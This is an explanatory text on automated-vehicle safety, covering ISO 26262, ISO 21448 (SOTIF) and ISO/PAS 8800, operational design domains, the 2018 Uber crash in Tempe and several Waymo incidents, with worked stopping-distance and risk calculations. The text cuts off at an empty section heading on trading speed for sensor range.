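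1. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every instruction. One test is enough here, with an object that is close and getting closer.
2. Branch coverage requires every decision to go both ways. That takes a further test in which the car does not brake.
3. Modified condition/decision coverage requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Here that takes three tests: both conditions true, only the first true, and only the second true.

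ISO 26262 highly recommends statement coverage at ASIL A, branch coverage from ASIL B upwards, and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) at ASIL D. MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n independent conditions, so the work grows quickly in complicated code. At ASIL D, functional safety assessors must also be independent of the department that developed the system, including its management and its authority to release the product.

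### Splitting a requirement between two parts

Developing a whole driving computer to ASIL D is expensive, and for some complex software nobody knows how to do it. ISO 26262 therefore allows ASIL decomposition, in which two independent parts share a requirement and each can fulfil it alone.

Engineers can split a requirement between two parts, but the two new grades must add up to the old one, counting QM as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4. An ASIL D requirement can therefore become B and B, C and A, or D and QM. Engineers write the original grade in brackets, as in B(D), because some obligations stay at that level, including the hardware failure-rate targets and the testing of the two parts together.

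Safety depends mainly on the two parts being independent. Engineers must show that a failure of one part cannot spread to the other, and that no single event can disable both. Two steering controllers that share a power supply do not meet this condition. Ariane 5's two guidance units would not meet it either, because they ran identical software.

Adding the grades is best seen as a convention for sharing out effort. The intuition behind it is that if the two parts were independent and each failed once in a thousand demands, both would fail together about once in a million. However, an ASIL is not a failure probability for software, and two teams can easily make the same mistake if they work from the same bad requirement. An engineer who relies on the arithmetic therefore needs good evidence of independence.

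### What the standard does not cover

Every part of ISO 26262 limits its scope to hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour and excludes the nominal performance of the electronics. The standard therefore covers a broken camera cable, but a working detector that misses a pedestrian against a low sun falls under a companion standard, ISO 21448.

Requiring the detector to find every pedestrian within 40 metres would do little to close this gap. Any miss would then violate the requirement and look like a malfunction, but nobody can verify the requirement without a complete definition of "pedestrian" in terms of camera images, and the training images used in place of that definition are incomplete.

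The usual software methods are also much less effective for neural networks. The code that runs a network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions for any image, and what the network has learned is stored in its numerical parameters. A few images can run practically every line of that code, so a detector could reach full code coverage at ASIL D and still fail to detect most children. Code review has the same problem, since the reviewer sees correct arithmetic and millions of numbers that nobody can trace to a requirement.

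ISO 26262 is still relevant to self-driving cars, whose brakes, steering, wiring and power supplies can break. The detector's computer can also malfunction, for instance if a memory fault changes one of the network's settings. The standard covers these failures well, and they matter more when there is no driver on board.

ISO 26262's concept of harm may be too narrow. Koopman (2024), in a talk on revising safety terminology, notes that the standard counts only physical injury to people. He proposes a wider notion of loss that includes damage to property and the environment, injury to animals and negative effects on society. For example, a robotaxi that blocks a street for an hour might injure no one but still be unacceptable to the city. Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, reports that practitioners at a workshop also saw a need to re-examine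 controllability when human and machine share control.

### The 2018 edition and its replacement

The second edition of ISO 26262, published in December 2018, is the one in force in December 2026. It replaced the 2011 edition and added requirements for trucks, buses and motorcycles, as well as guidance on semiconductors and fault tolerance. ISO reviewed the software part in 2024 and confirmed it as current.

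Work on a third edition formally began in October 2024 and is well advanced. *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives Part 3 a new title, "Product development at the item level". On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes. Voting ends in early January 2027. The hardware part entered the same stage that day, according to ISO.

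The testing company UL expected the third edition of ISO 26262 to be published in 2027. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) lists updates for artificial intelligence among the topics the new edition needs to cover. These updates may give engineers better ways to develop a learned component, but the scope of the October draft still excludes nominal performance.

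## Hazards when nothing is broken: ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 21448 is the standard for hazards that arise while every part works as its designers intended. Its subject is the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the "absence of unreasonable risk due to a hazard caused by functional insufficiencies". A functional insufficiency is a weakness in what engineers specified or in what the equipment can do. The definition of functional safety is the same except for the cause, which is a malfunction. The same part can produce both kinds of hazard:

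| Part | Malfunction (ISO 26262) | Insufficiency (ISO 21448) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | A cable breaks and the images stop | Low sun hides a pedestrian in the image |
| Lidar | The unit loses power | Fog reflects enough light to look like an obstacle |
| Planning software | A memory fault corrupts the path | Nobody specified what to do about people who cross away from a crosswalk |
| Brakes | The brake controller shuts down | A wet road lengthens the stop beyond what the planner assumes |

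A dead camera is in some ways easier to handle than one blinded by the sun. The dead camera stops sending images, so a simple monitor can detect the failure and stop the car. The blinded camera keeps sending images on time and in the right format, so a monitor that only checks for a signal will miss the problem. A more reliable camera of the same type wouldn't help, because the sun would blind it too.

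ISO concedes that these insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, but treats them separately because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and because the remedies differ. Insufficiencies can also arise outside the software. ISO's examples include the optical quality of the windscreen in front of a camera and a mounting that lets a sensor vibrate. ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a Level 2 driver who stops watching the road, but not cyberattacks.

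A low grade under ISO 26262 doesn't exempt a feature from analysis under ISO 21448 (SOTIF). In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) analysed the hazard of a Level 2 hands-off feature switching on where it shouldn't. They graded it QM, the class that needs no special measures against malfunctions, because the driver remains responsible. Their SOTIF analysis still found a risk of severe injury that needed further assessment. This is a worked illustration rather than a record of incidents, but the reasoning is sound, because a QM grade is little evidence of how well a working function performs.

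### From a triggering condition to a crash

An insufficiency of specification is a missing or wrong requirement, and a performance insufficiency is a technical limit. Either can sit in a car for years without effect. It becomes dangerous when the car meets a triggering condition, a circumstance that brings the weakness out. With low sun, the sequence might be:

1. The sun stands low and straight ahead, which is the triggering condition.
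2. The camera can't capture such a wide range of brightness, and the detector misses a pedestrian.
3. No other sensor makes up for the miss, so the car doesn't brake.
4. The pedestrian is in the car's path, nobody takes control, and the car hits her.

Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, worked through this kind of analysis for a robot vehicle with four lidars and automatic emergency braking. They started from clear weather, dry asphalt and a stationary object ahead, then added one triggering condition at a time. Their formula for the minimum distance at which the robot must start its response is

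d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b)

where v is the speed, ρ the response time, a the greatest acceleration during that time and b the braking that the robot can count on. At 50 km/h, with a one-second response, 2 m/s² of acceleration and 5 m/s² of braking, this gives 40 metres.

Heavy snow could shorten the lidars' range so much that the robot detects the object too late. Heavy fog could make the robot brake for nothing, because the lidars register droplets as objects. In heavy rain the lidars may work well enough, but the formula underestimates the stopping distance because the robot brakes less effectively on a wet road. If its deceleration falls to 3 m/s², for example, it needs 57 metres to stop.

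Expósito Jiménez and colleagues suggest adding radar for snow, and better detection software and additional sensors for fog. For rain, they suggest software that recognises it and allows for weaker braking. Their ratings come from discussion among experts rather than from driving in snow, so engineers can use the analysis to decide what to test but still need to run the tests.

### Known and unknown scenarios

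ISO 21448 divides the situations a car may meet into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car stops for a pedestrian in daylight, as tested | The detector misses pedestrians against a low sun |
| Unknown | The car copes with a carnival float that nobody tested | The car misbehaves in a situation that nobody has thought of |

The aim is to make both hazardous areas small enough. For a known hazardous scenario, engineers can improve the design, restrict where the function works or have it hand control to someone else, and then test the result. They have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios using simulation, test tracks and long periods of driving. Finding one moves it into the known area, where engineers can work on it, but doesn't by itself make the car safer.

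### Acceptable risk as a chain of probabilities

ISO 21448 requires an acceptance criterion, such as no more than one accident in a given number of kilometres. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues list several principles for choosing one. One is that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. Another is that developers must reduce its risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

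A criterion for injuries is hard to test directly because injuries are rare. Engineers can instead work back to the behaviour that leads to them:

A = R × P(exposure | behaviour) × P(no control | exposure) × P(injury | no control)

Here A is the acceptable rate of injury and R is the rate of the hazardous behaviour. The vertical bar means "given", so each probability applies to cases where the previous step has happened.

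Suppose a developer accepts one serious injury from false emergency braking per 10 million hours of driving (all figures here are invented). One false braking in 10 happens with a vehicle close behind, one in 10 of the following drivers can't avoid a collision, and one collision in 100 causes a serious injury. The car can then brake falsely up to once per 1,000 hours without exceeding the accepted injury rate, and a small fleet can check this within weeks.

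The permitted rate of false braking depends on the traffic where it happens. If shadows under motorway bridges cause most of the false braking, and traffic there is dense, a vehicle might be close behind in half of the events. The permitted rate then falls to one per 5,000 hours. Using the average traffic density would give a limit five times too high.

By the same reasoning, a high average test score can hide a condition in which the detector fails far more often. Suppose low sun accounts for 1% of encounters with pedestrians, and the detector misses one pedestrian in 100 in low sun but only one in 100,000 elsewhere. It finds about 99.99% of pedestrians overall, but roughly nine-tenths of its misses occur in low sun.

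### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for machine learning

ISO 21448 identifies machine learning as a source of insufficiencies but doesn't give detailed instructions for training a safe detector. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, addresses that gap. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which requires less consensus than a full ISO standard.

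ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions in AI systems and extends ISO 21448 to cover their insufficiencies. Engineers still analyze hazards at the vehicle level, so they must know which hazards matter before they apply the document to a detector. They then derive safety requirements for the AI element, choose an architecture, test the element, and plan how to monitor and retrain it in service.

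The biggest change concerns data. Training images largely determine what a detector does, so ISO/PAS 8800 gives data sets a safety life cycle of their own, with requirements, design, safety analysis, verification, validation and maintenance. A chain of requirements for the low-sun case might look like this:

- The vehicle must not hit a pedestrian who steps into its lane in daylight.
- The perception system must detect her at least 40 metres ahead.
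- The detector must miss no more than a stated share of pedestrians at that distance when the sun is close to the centre of the image.
- The data set must contain enough such images, with people of different ages and clothing, and no street may appear in both the training and the test images.

An inspector can check the last requirement. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil et al., 2025) proposes tracing each safety requirement to a measurable property of the data in this way. It also describes the "data flywheel", in which a developer collects a fleet's errors, relabels the images, retrains the model and sends it back to the cars. This can steadily fill gaps in the data, but only if someone or something notices the errors. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian and narrowly passes them, the error may not be flagged. Each retraining also produces a new detector, so ISO/PAS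 8800 covers renewed validation and approval.

ISO acknowledges that AI uses vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptable risk, so each developer has to argue that the risk in its own project is acceptable. Two companies could therefore both follow ISO/PAS 8800 and set very different limits on how often a system may fail to detect a child. ISO already lists the document as due for revision. A second edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, is also in preparation and had reached the working draft stage by July 2026.

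### The "4+1" principles and learned components

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, describe gaps that developers must close before they can assure AI-based systems as well as conventional safety-critical ones. A separate yardstick, the "4+1" principles of software safety, helps to locate such gaps. Four of the principles concern the software and one concerns confidence, and each runs into trouble with a pedestrian detector:

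| Principle | Problem with a learned detector |
|---|---|
| Requirements must address the software's part in each hazard | Nobody can fully define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels |
| The intent of the requirements must survive as engineers break them down | Training sets millions of parameters, and no engineer decides what each one is for |
| The software must satisfy its requirements | Tests cover a sample of images, and a slightly different image can give a different result |
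| Engineers must identify and control hazardous behaviour that the software introduces | The detector may rely on the background, and nobody can read this off its parameters |
| Confidence must match the risk (the "+1") | There is no agreed way to turn test scores and data reviews into the confidence that ASIL D demands |

Conventional software can violate these principles too. The Mars lander's incomplete requirements, for example, violated the first. Learned components differ most from conventional software on the second.

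Burton and colleagues analyse the causes of uncertainty in safety arguments for AI-based systems and identify extensions to conventional methods. They write only that a combination of these "may go some way" to reducing the gaps in assurance.

### The Tempe crash of March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the driving system had reported no sensor or system failures. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and moving at 71 km/h. Braking at 7 m/s² from that speed would have stopped the car in 28 metres.

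The software classified her as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
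| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software classified the woman wrongly throughout, but those errors needn't have been fatal. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It had tracked her across most of the road but kept treating her as a new object. It assumed that an "other" object was stationary and that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. The designers also hadn't assigned a goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although the software could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's movement if the classification didn't change.

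The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay emergency braking for one second, because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision without decelerating at more than 7 m/s² or increasing the deceleration by more than 5 m/s² each second. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 63 km/h.

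Under those limits, the car needed 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, longer than the time left. Police tests showed the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. The car was roughly 22 metres from her when the pause began. If it had braked fully at that point, with the brake delays the European rules assume, it would have hit her at about 28 km/h, or perhaps missed her, because she would have had more time to get clear.

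Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during self-driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, the standard car also avoided a dummy or slowed considerably.

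The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. She had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, while her phone streamed a television show. The NTSB also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of operators. Uber had no safety division, and it had removed the second operator from its cars some months before the crash.

### Which standard would have caught what

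Strictly speaking, none of these standards would have led anyone to find these weaknesses, because a preliminary version of ISO 21448 appeared only in 2019, and both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 apply to series-production vehicles, not converted test cars. Asking which analysis would have revealed each weakness is still useful.

ISO 26262 would probably have helped least, since nothing malfunctioned. An analysis of the modified brake system might have revealed the conflict between the two sets of commands. But switching off the Volvo's system resolves that conflict, and a function that engineers deliberately disabled isn't malfunctioning.

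ISO 21448 fits much better. The missing crossing goal and the discarded tracking history are insufficiencies of specification, and a pedestrian away from a crosswalk is an obvious triggering condition. An analysis of foreseeable misuse should have covered an operator who stops watching. The braking pause is a harder case because Uber introduced it to control another SOTIF hazard, false emergency braking. A thorough analysis would have weighed that hazard against the increased risk of missed braking.

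ISO/PAS 8800 is relevant to the unstable classification because its data analysis might have led someone to ask how many training images showed people pushing bicycles at night. The NTSB doesn't report what the training data contained, so it isn't clear that more images would have helped. The car could have stopped without identifying the woman if it had kept the object's tracking history and braked for anything solid moving towards its lane.

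The crash also complicates the division into known and unknown scenarios, because Uber's operators knew about a scenario that the software's design didn't account for. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators said they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered such encounters. Uber later changed the software to keep the tracking history, allow for such crossings and brake without the pause. In the company's simulation, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash.

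### Can anyone list the unknown?

A critic can object that ISO 21448 is impossible to satisfy, because nobody can list triggering conditions that nobody has thought of. Even the known conditions have too many combinations to test. Twenty conditions, such as rain, sun angle and road surface, each at three levels, give about 3.5 billion combinations. Testing every pair of conditions takes only 1,710 cases, but that can miss a hazard that arises only when low sun, a wet road and a dark coat occur together.

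One reply is that developers need evidence that the remaining unknown scenarios cause harm rarely enough, not a complete list of scenarios, which is impossible to produce. Long-term driving and simulation can in principle provide that evidence, but gathering it is very demanding because rare harm takes an enormous amount of driving to measure.

Another reply is to design for the effect instead of the cause. Many conditions can make a classification unstable or two sensors disagree, and the car can slow down whenever either happens. In Tempe, the repeated changes of classification were a warning, whatever their cause. The drawback is more false braking, which Uber was trying to avoid. After the crash, Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the pause, but it tested at no more than 40 km/h, which doesn't show that the same would hold at its earlier limit of 72 km/h.

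Designing for the effect also fails when the car detects nothing wrong. If every sensor misses a pedestrian and the software reports a clear road with high confidence, nothing triggers the car to slow down. ISO 21448 relies on monitoring cars in service to catch such cases, a provision added in the 2022 edition. Monitoring can prevent a second crash of the same kind, and sometimes a near miss reveals the danger before any crash. The objection therefore stands for some unknown conditions, and people on the road bear the risk until those conditions are discovered.

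## Operational design domains: stating where and when a vehicle may drive itself

A developer who cannot list every dangerous situation can still reduce their number by restricting where and when the vehicle drives itself. The operational design domain (ODD) states those restrictions. J3016 defines it as the operating conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function", such as certain places, weather, times of day, roads or traffic. An ODD therefore states what the engineers designed for, and showing that the vehicle is safe in those conditions requires separate evidence.

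It is easy to confuse an ODD with the conditions a vehicle meets or the data its developers trained it on. Take a driverless shuttle in a harbour district (all details invented):

| Term | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | Conditions the engineers designed for | Roads up to 50 km/h, daylight, visibility of at least 150 metres, no snow |
| Target operating domain | Conditions at the place of deployment | Narrow streets, 20 foggy mornings and 2 days of snow a year |
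| Current operational domain | Conditions around the vehicle now | Drizzle, visibility of 400 metres, roadworks on one corner |
| Training data | Conditions in the examples the model learned from | Mostly dry streets in an inland city |

By comparing the ODD with the target operating domain, the operator can work out that the shuttle will miss about 22 mornings a year. Whether the shuttle may drive right now depends on how current conditions compare with the ODD.

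Training data should follow from the ODD but rarely matches it. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 practitioners at five companies. Interviewees described sorting camera images by the ODD's categories to find gaps, then collecting more images from weak areas such as night or snow. They also said that some images, such as those with animals, are hard to find. A deer at dusk can therefore be within the ODD but almost absent from the training data. Training data can also cover conditions outside the ODD. A shuttle whose tyres can't grip snow shouldn't drive itself in snow, even if its detector was trained on snowy images.

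### Writing an ODD as logical conditions

ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, gives engineers a common list of attributes for specifying an ODD. It has three groups:

- Scenery includes road types, junctions, tunnels, the road surface and temporary structures such as roadworks.
- Environmental conditions include weather, light, smoke, dust and connectivity.
- Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

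Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that such a list describes roads in general, not the ODD of a particular system. Engineers still have to choose which values their vehicle can accept, and the right choice changes with the sensors.

Shakeri treats each attribute as a variable with a set of possible values. The operational domain (OD) is every combination of those values:

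OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

Here D₁ is the set of values for the first attribute, D₂ the set for the second, and so on. With three road types, and pedestrians either present or absent, there are six combinations. The ODD is the subset that satisfies a specification. Shakeri's example is a system for motorways without pedestrians:

(road type = motorway) ∧ (pedestrian present = false) ∧ (speed < 60 km/h)

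The symbol ∧ means "and", so a single false condition makes the whole specification false. A car travelling at 52 km/h on an ordinary motorway is inside this ODD. If someone climbs out of a broken-down van ahead, the car is outside it, even though the car has done nothing different. Speed is the only one of the three conditions that the car controls directly.

Even this small example shows why precise notation helps. The verbal description allows Shakeri's system to drive at "up to" 60 km/h, but the formula requires a speed below 60, so the two differ on whether the car may drive at exactly 60.

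A specification also needs a rule for whatever it leaves out. One option, which Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, is to accept any value of an attribute that the specification doesn't mention. The motorway example doesn't mention weather, so under this assumption the car may drive in a blizzard. The opposite rule, forbidding whatever isn't mentioned, would stop the car from driving itself until someone had listed every attribute.

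### Conditions the vehicle cannot measure

Suppose the engineers add a fourth condition, (smoke = false), but the car has no means of detecting smoke. Even when the first three conditions are true, the software can't determine whether the car is inside its ODD. If it treats the unknown condition as unmet, the car never drives itself. If it treats the condition as met, the car will drive itself even in smoke, so adding the condition has no effect.

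Engineers can add a sensor or measure a related condition instead. If a car can't recognise ice ahead, they could bar it from driving below 3°C, though this would also rule out many dry winter days when the road is fine. The operator can also get the information from elsewhere, such as a weather service, a map or a member of staff. The restriction then depends on the quality of the report and of the radio link that delivers it. A forecast for a whole city, for example, gives little information about flooding under a particular bridge.

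Measurements can also be wrong. Suppose the shuttle needs 150 metres of visibility, and its estimate may be up to 20% too high. A reading of 150 metres could then mean a true visibility of 125, so the shuttle has to treat a reading of 180 as its limit. Shakeri leaves such errors to future work, along with how long a condition may be false before it counts. If visibility hovers around the limit, a shuttle with a single threshold would keep stopping and starting. A common solution is to require a clearly higher reading, perhaps 220 metres, before the shuttle drives again.

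### Leaving the ODD

ODD monitoring means repeatedly checking measured conditions against the specification. Practitioners interviewed by Habibullah and colleagues described detecting an ODD exit as a distinct problem. The car has to detect that a condition no longer holds, or soon won't, and then either hand over to a human or reach a minimal risk condition while it still can.

Some exits from the ODD are easy to predict. The end of a motorway is on the map, so a Level 3 car can ask the driver to take over well in advance. At 60 km/h, the car covers 167 metres in the 10 seconds a driver might need to take over. A pedestrian on the motorway also puts the car outside its ODD, but if the pedestrian appears 80 metres ahead, there is too little time for a handover and the car has to brake by itself.

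A vehicle therefore needs to be able to stop safely even in conditions where it isn't allowed to drive itself, so engineers can't ignore a condition just because the ODD excludes it. Stopping safely is demanding because pulling over involves much of the driving task, including checking that the shoulder is clear.

A sudden fog bank shows how tight the timing can be. Suppose a car enters one at 110 km/h and can now detect objects only 60 metres ahead. With one second to respond and braking at 6 m/s², it needs 108 metres to stop. It would hit a stationary lorry at the edge of its detection range at about 87 km/h. The highest speed v at which it could stop within those 60 metres is given by

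v + v²/(2 × 6) = 60

which works out at 21.5 m/s, or 77 km/h. If the car takes a second to recognise the fog and then slows at 4 m/s², it drives too fast for what it can detect for just over three seconds and about 90 metres.

A car that checks visibility only at its own position therefore detects the fog too late. It has to detect the fog bank before entering it, or get a warning from another vehicle or a weather station. If neither is reliable, it has to drive more slowly wherever fog banks are likely, even in clear air. Stopping in the fog creates a hazard for the traffic behind, so slowing down and continuing to the next exit may well be safer.

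### What Waymo's California ODD permits

Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, had to file its ODD with California's regulators. Its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) contains a version that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved on 21 November 2025.

| Attribute | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways | None named |
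| Speed | All speed limits | None |
| Weather | All rain, fog and other conditions | Driverless operation with widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Time | All hours | None |
| Area | Mapped parts of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego and Sacramento | Everywhere else |

This is a very broad ODD. Waymo's first California permit for tests without a safety driver already allowed driving by day and night, in fog, and on highways with 65 mph (105 km/h) limits, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018). However, the permit applied only within a small mapped area. Before the 2025 expansion, Waymo could operate in Northern California only on the San Francisco Peninsula and in San Jose, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

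The filing contains almost no numbers. It includes all fog in the operating domain without setting a minimum visibility. Waymo adds only that its cars tend to slow down as fog thickens, because surrounding traffic does too. It doesn't link the car's speed to how far the sensors can detect an obstacle, which is what an engineer would most want to check.

Waymo can also set tighter limits within the approved ODD at any time, for some or all of its cars, so the limits on a given day may be much narrower than the published ODD. Waymo says that a car that encounters conditions outside its current limits can reach a minimal risk condition.

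Permission to drive on freeways can be too broad if the software can't reliably handle construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in April 2026. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

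The problem returned on 5 November, when three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101. The DMV barred Waymo from California freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Before it lifts the restriction, the DMV wants proof that the system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

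The DMV excluded freeways from the ODD altogether, a limit that a car can enforce by checking its map. Excluding only closed lanes would not have kept these cars out of them if they did not recognise the closures. The freeway exclusion also prevents Waymo from making many safe trips.

### Flooded streets

A self-driving car can detect flood water and still respond wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit detected flood water that might be impassable, slowed down, but drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 driving systems with this defect and warns that entering such water can cause a loss of control.

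Waymo's filed ODD included all rain but didn't mention standing water, which can remain long after the rain stops. On the day of the incident, the company narrowed its operating limits, using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. These restrictions rely on predicting where water might be. NHTSA lists them as an interim remedy while Waymo developed a final one.

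Stopping for floodwater can also block traffic. During a storm on 18 November 2026, a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street in San Francisco. It blocked one of the few passable lanes and worsened the traffic jam, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026). Waymo suspended its Bay Area service that day. The following Monday, it paused service before the next storm arrived because of rain and tide forecasts, according to *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (ABC News, 2026).

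Pausing early is the cautious choice when many cars are likely to leave their ODD at about the same time, because a hundred stopped cars could block an evacuation route.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Fortune (2025) described videos of Waymo cars stopped before or in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them.

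Waymo's ODD didn't mention working traffic lights, so under the permissive assumption it included the dark intersections. The cars could also handle these intersections, at least individually. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation before it proceeds. The outage produced so many requests at once that they backed up, and the delayed responses added to the congestion.

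Suppose remote staff can answer 200 requests for help an hour and normally receive 50, but an outage raises that to 300 (all figures invented). The backlog grows by 100 requests an hour, so a car that asks for help one hour into the outage waits in the road for 30 minutes (100/200 of an hour).

Checking each car separately against its ODD would miss this problem, because road type and weather describe one vehicle's surroundings, while the backlog depends on how many vehicles request help at once. Smith makes a related point about robotaxis that blocked other robotaxis. Clearing them may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

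Lost connections may have contributed too. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut knocked out mobile networks, but Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. It is unclear how many cars were waiting for an answer and how many had no connection.

Waymo paused its service during the outage, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then promised to revise its emergency plans and began updating its software to give cars information about regional outages, so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". The cars should then send fewer confirmation requests, which should reduce the backlog. But Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution, and its account gives no figures on how often they corrected a car's decision, so it is hard to know how much the change reduces safety.

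Under rules California announced in April 2026, emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave and may not enter, according to Sierra Daily News. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports a two-minute limit for directing a fleet to leave or avoid the area. Sensors cannot detect such a zone, so the car must receive a message about it, and a disaster that requires the zone may also cut off the network that carries the message.

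### Can a narrow ODD make any system look safe?

A critic can argue that a company could narrow its ODD until even a poor system looks safe, for example by excluding cyclists if its car hits them. In the extreme case, a system with an empty ODD would have no crashes because it would never drive. Shakeri defines an ODD as the conditions in which engineers designed the system to operate safely, so a company might also be tempted to declare after every crash that the car was outside its ODD.

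Excluding difficult conditions from an operational design domain (ODD) is a real danger if people judge the ODD only as a document. Comparing it with the target operating domain removes much of the advantage of excluding them. A car whose ODD excludes cyclists can't serve a city street, because cyclists will appear there regardless of the specification, and the car must handle them at least well enough to stop.

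Narrowing an ODD can also replace one risk with another. Suppose an excluded condition comes up once in every 100 hours of driving. In a fleet of 3,800 cars, each driving 10 hours a day, cars would leave the ODD 380 times a day. Some of them would stop in a live traffic lane. A safety record that counts only crashes inside the ODD would leave out any harm caused by these exits, so a regulator should ask how many exits there were and how each one ended.

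The objection is still partly valid when a company can change its limits without publishing them. Waymo's response to the flood did keep cars away from risky roads, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a better safety record comes from better driving or from avoiding difficult places. Both can make passengers safer, but only better driving supports a claim that the system can handle more conditions.

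### Would a general enough driver need an ODD?

The opposite objection is that only limited systems need an ODD. Human drivers judge the conditions, slow down and sometimes stay at home, all without a list of permitted visibilities and road types. J3016 reserves Level 5 for a system without such limits, and Waymo's filing, which covers all roads, speeds and hours, is already fairly close to that on paper.

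The objection is partly right. A car that always drives slowly enough to stop within the distance it can detect needs fewer separate rules for fog, rain and darkness. Adding more and more attributes to an ODD, or dividing it into many micro-ODDs with their own limits, can be a clumsy substitute for this speed rule.

General-purpose driving software still depends on the car's tyres, brakes and sensors, and improving the software doesn't increase the car's grip on ice. The software must also detect conditions it can't handle, such as thick fog. Removing the operational design domain would move the decision about where and when the car can drive itself into the software, where a regulator would find it harder to inspect.

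A broad ODD also commits the developer to handling more situations, because under the permissive assumption the car has to cope with everything the specification doesn't exclude. Waymo included all freeways in its ODD, so its cars had to deal with every lane closure on them. The DMV withdrew Waymo's permission to drive on freeways after the cars repeatedly drove into construction zones.

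## From operating conditions to sensors: range, resolution and weather

If a car's ODD includes freeways, the car must be able to stop from freeway speed, and its sensors must detect an obstacle early enough for that. A car that travels at speed v, takes a time t to respond and then slows at a steady rate a stops in

d = vt + v²/(2a)

The first term is the distance the car travels before the brakes engage. The second is the braking distance, since the car takes v/a seconds to stop and averages half its initial speed during that time.

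### Trading speed for range

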